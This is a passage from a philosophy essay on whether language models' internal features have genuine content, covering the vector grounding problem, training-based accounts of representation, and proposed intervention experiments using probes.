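Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on training history but argue for a stronger conclusion. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about whether someone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since each entry would lead only to more unknown characters. Harnad raised the problem for symbolic programs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call the corresponding problem for networks the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", including links to the senses and to other words, and argue that the only relevant one here is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it refers to. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, considers the problem unsolved but agrees with them on this point.

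On one account, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through a history of selection. Language models, on this account, meet the first requirement indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they have learned about it from others. The people who wrote a model's training data were connected to the world in similar ways, and the model is connected to it through them.

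The second requirement is meant to supply a standard of correctness. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, which can only make its states right or wrong about language. To show how training can add another standard, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank the two answers in each pair only by how true they are. Training then makes the higher-ranked answers more probable and the lower-ranked ones less so. The internal states that survive this process do so because they carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers. If such a state later leads to a false answer, it has failed by a standard that concerns the world.

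This argument has at least two gaps. One is that judges can only reward what they believe to be true. If none of them had heard about Kraków, they would prefer "Warsaw", and training would favour states that track the judges' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that those beliefs usually depend on the facts, so training still favours accuracy on the whole. This reply seems right for topics judges can check, but less so where many people share a misconception.

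The other gap, like the one in Goldstein and Levinstein's argument from selection, concerns individual features. A model probably has states that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge before anyone ranks its answers for preference training. Common methods of preference training keep the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour, so the bridge latent might not acquire a new function at this stage.

In response to Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post about the paper, a reader objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for representation, then representation is very common, and Ramsey would ask what such a state does that a mere relay does not. Coelho Mollo and Millière give part of an answer in the post, where they write that a good theory of content for networks has to separate content from correlation,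 explain error and help us predict the effects of interventions. A controller that meets these demands might count as having very simple representations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough by itself. Their best examples are models of board games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move. They point out that adding pictures or a robot body would not automatically solve the problem. A model that receives pixels could still represent only patterns of pixels if its training never rewarded anything else. The bridge latent's response to photographs therefore shows that it isn't tied to the bridge's name, but doesn't show that it stands for the bridge.

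In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that probes and interventions can show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but not that the state can be correct or incorrect. Showing that requires a theory of what the state is supposed to do. They find converging evidence that language models represent grammatical properties, such as whether a subject is singular, because predicting the next word puts strong pressure on a model to track them. They say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models exploit correspondences with structures in the world outside language. Millière is also an author of the vector grounding argument, so the survey's sympathetic account of it is not independent support.

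Millière and Buckner also reject the common sceptical argument that because training rewarded only token prediction, predicting tokens is all a model does. They call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out later training, and it confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full description of how the system works. The same reply can be made to the octopus argument, since what the octopus hears doesn't determine what it builds inside itself to predict the next signal.

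A model's sentences might refer to the bridge even if none of its internal states do. Philosophers who follow Saul Kripke hold that a name refers to something through a chain of earlier uses, and the survey describes several who think models can join such chains. On one of these views, by Lederman and Mahowald, a model's words inherit their meaning from the human texts it learned from, much as a photocopied guidebook still refers to the bridge. This view doesn't easily explain how models can introduce new names, such as a name for part of a picture they have just made out of typed characters. It also doesn't help to show that a learned feature represents anything, because a photocopier can copy the guidebook without having any states that represent bridges.

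Even if a feature has content, its label may be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training rewards distinctions that people have no use for. This would give new support to Smolensky's idea that the meanings inside a network need not match our concepts. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists some latents in Claude that have no ordinary names, including ones for the second item in a list and for situations where something is being corrected. These are understandable once described, but several seem to concern how texts are organised more than what they are about.

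### What compression leaves behind

Kelly's own objection is that when a language model compresses its training texts, it preserves statistical patterns that recur across texts but not the relations between a particular statement and the evidence for it. Suppose a thousand texts give 1937 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and one of their writers had checked the records. Training makes "1937" a likely answer, but the weights need not preserve which writer checked or what the records contained. The model may also learn that people often write "according to official records" before a date. It can then produce that phrase without having any record that the phrase refers to.

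Kelly concludes that models produce well-structured statements without the links to evidence that normally make a representation accountable. He thinks better prediction can't restore these links because a model can reproduce the form of a citation without its function.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a model's output as testimony, but it has little bearing on whether the model's states have content. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France can't remember where they learned it, but their belief is still about Paris. Kelly accepts that learned features play a causal role, and he calls language models systems of "representational compression". His argument also concerns what survives in the weights, but a model can still draw on a document in the prompt while it writes.

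The lost links do matter for correcting mistakes. Someone who remembers reading about Warsaw in an old atlas has a reason to check whether the information is out of date. A model that has kept only the association has no comparable reason stored with it, so its states are harder to correct, but they can still be about Poland.

### Separating the world from the text

Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model exploits its vectors' correspondence with the world or with word statistics. The experiment needs cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, texts about Australia probably mention Sydney more often than the capital, Canberra, and texts about Nigeria may mention Lagos more often than Abuja. A researcher would adjust the vectors in some layer so that the relations between countries and cities match the real capitals more closely, and in a separate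 run would adjust them to match the word statistics more closely. If the first change improves the model's performance more than the second, this is evidence that the model exploits the correspondence with the world.

The measure of performance has to fit the model's training. For a model trained only to predict text, Williams would measure the probability it assigns to the words that actually follow, across a wide range of contexts. He would count true answers if the training also rewarded truth.

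Chen and colleagues ran part of such an experiment in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When a prompt mentioned Tokyo, for example, they pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probe associated with Tokyo's real position. They then tested whether the model could name the country a city is in. Pushing the activations away from the real position made the answers much worse, and pushing them towards it helped slightly. This is evidence that the models use the activations that the probes read. But Williams points out that neither model's training had rewarded truth, so true answers were the wrong measure. The researchers also didn't try a rival change to the activations based on how often the names occur together.

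Choosing that rival is hard. Simple counts would link Australia to Sydney, but the words that follow "the capital of Australia is" mostly name Canberra, so a model could get the capital right from richer statistics about text. If the researcher compares the real map only with simple counts, the map may fit better even though the model relies only on words. But a more detailed rival will agree more closely with the facts, which leaves fewer cases that can distinguish it from the map.

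An invented world would give researchers more control. They could write texts about an imaginary island that put several towns in the wrong places, and keep a correct map. After training a model on the texts, they would train two copies of it further, rewarding one for answers that agree with the texts and the other for answers that agree with the map. This further training would use only some of the misplaced towns and only questions about distance. The researchers would then ask both copies new questions about the same towns, such as which of them a traveller passes on the way to the coast.

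If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about what training can do, the internal positions of those towns should move towards their positions on the map in the second copy but not in the first. The second copy should then answer the new questions correctly, and moving a town back to its old internal position should bring back the old mistakes. If the second copy has instead learned only a separate correction for each kind of question it was trained on, its internal positions will still match the texts, and it will give the traveller wrong directions.
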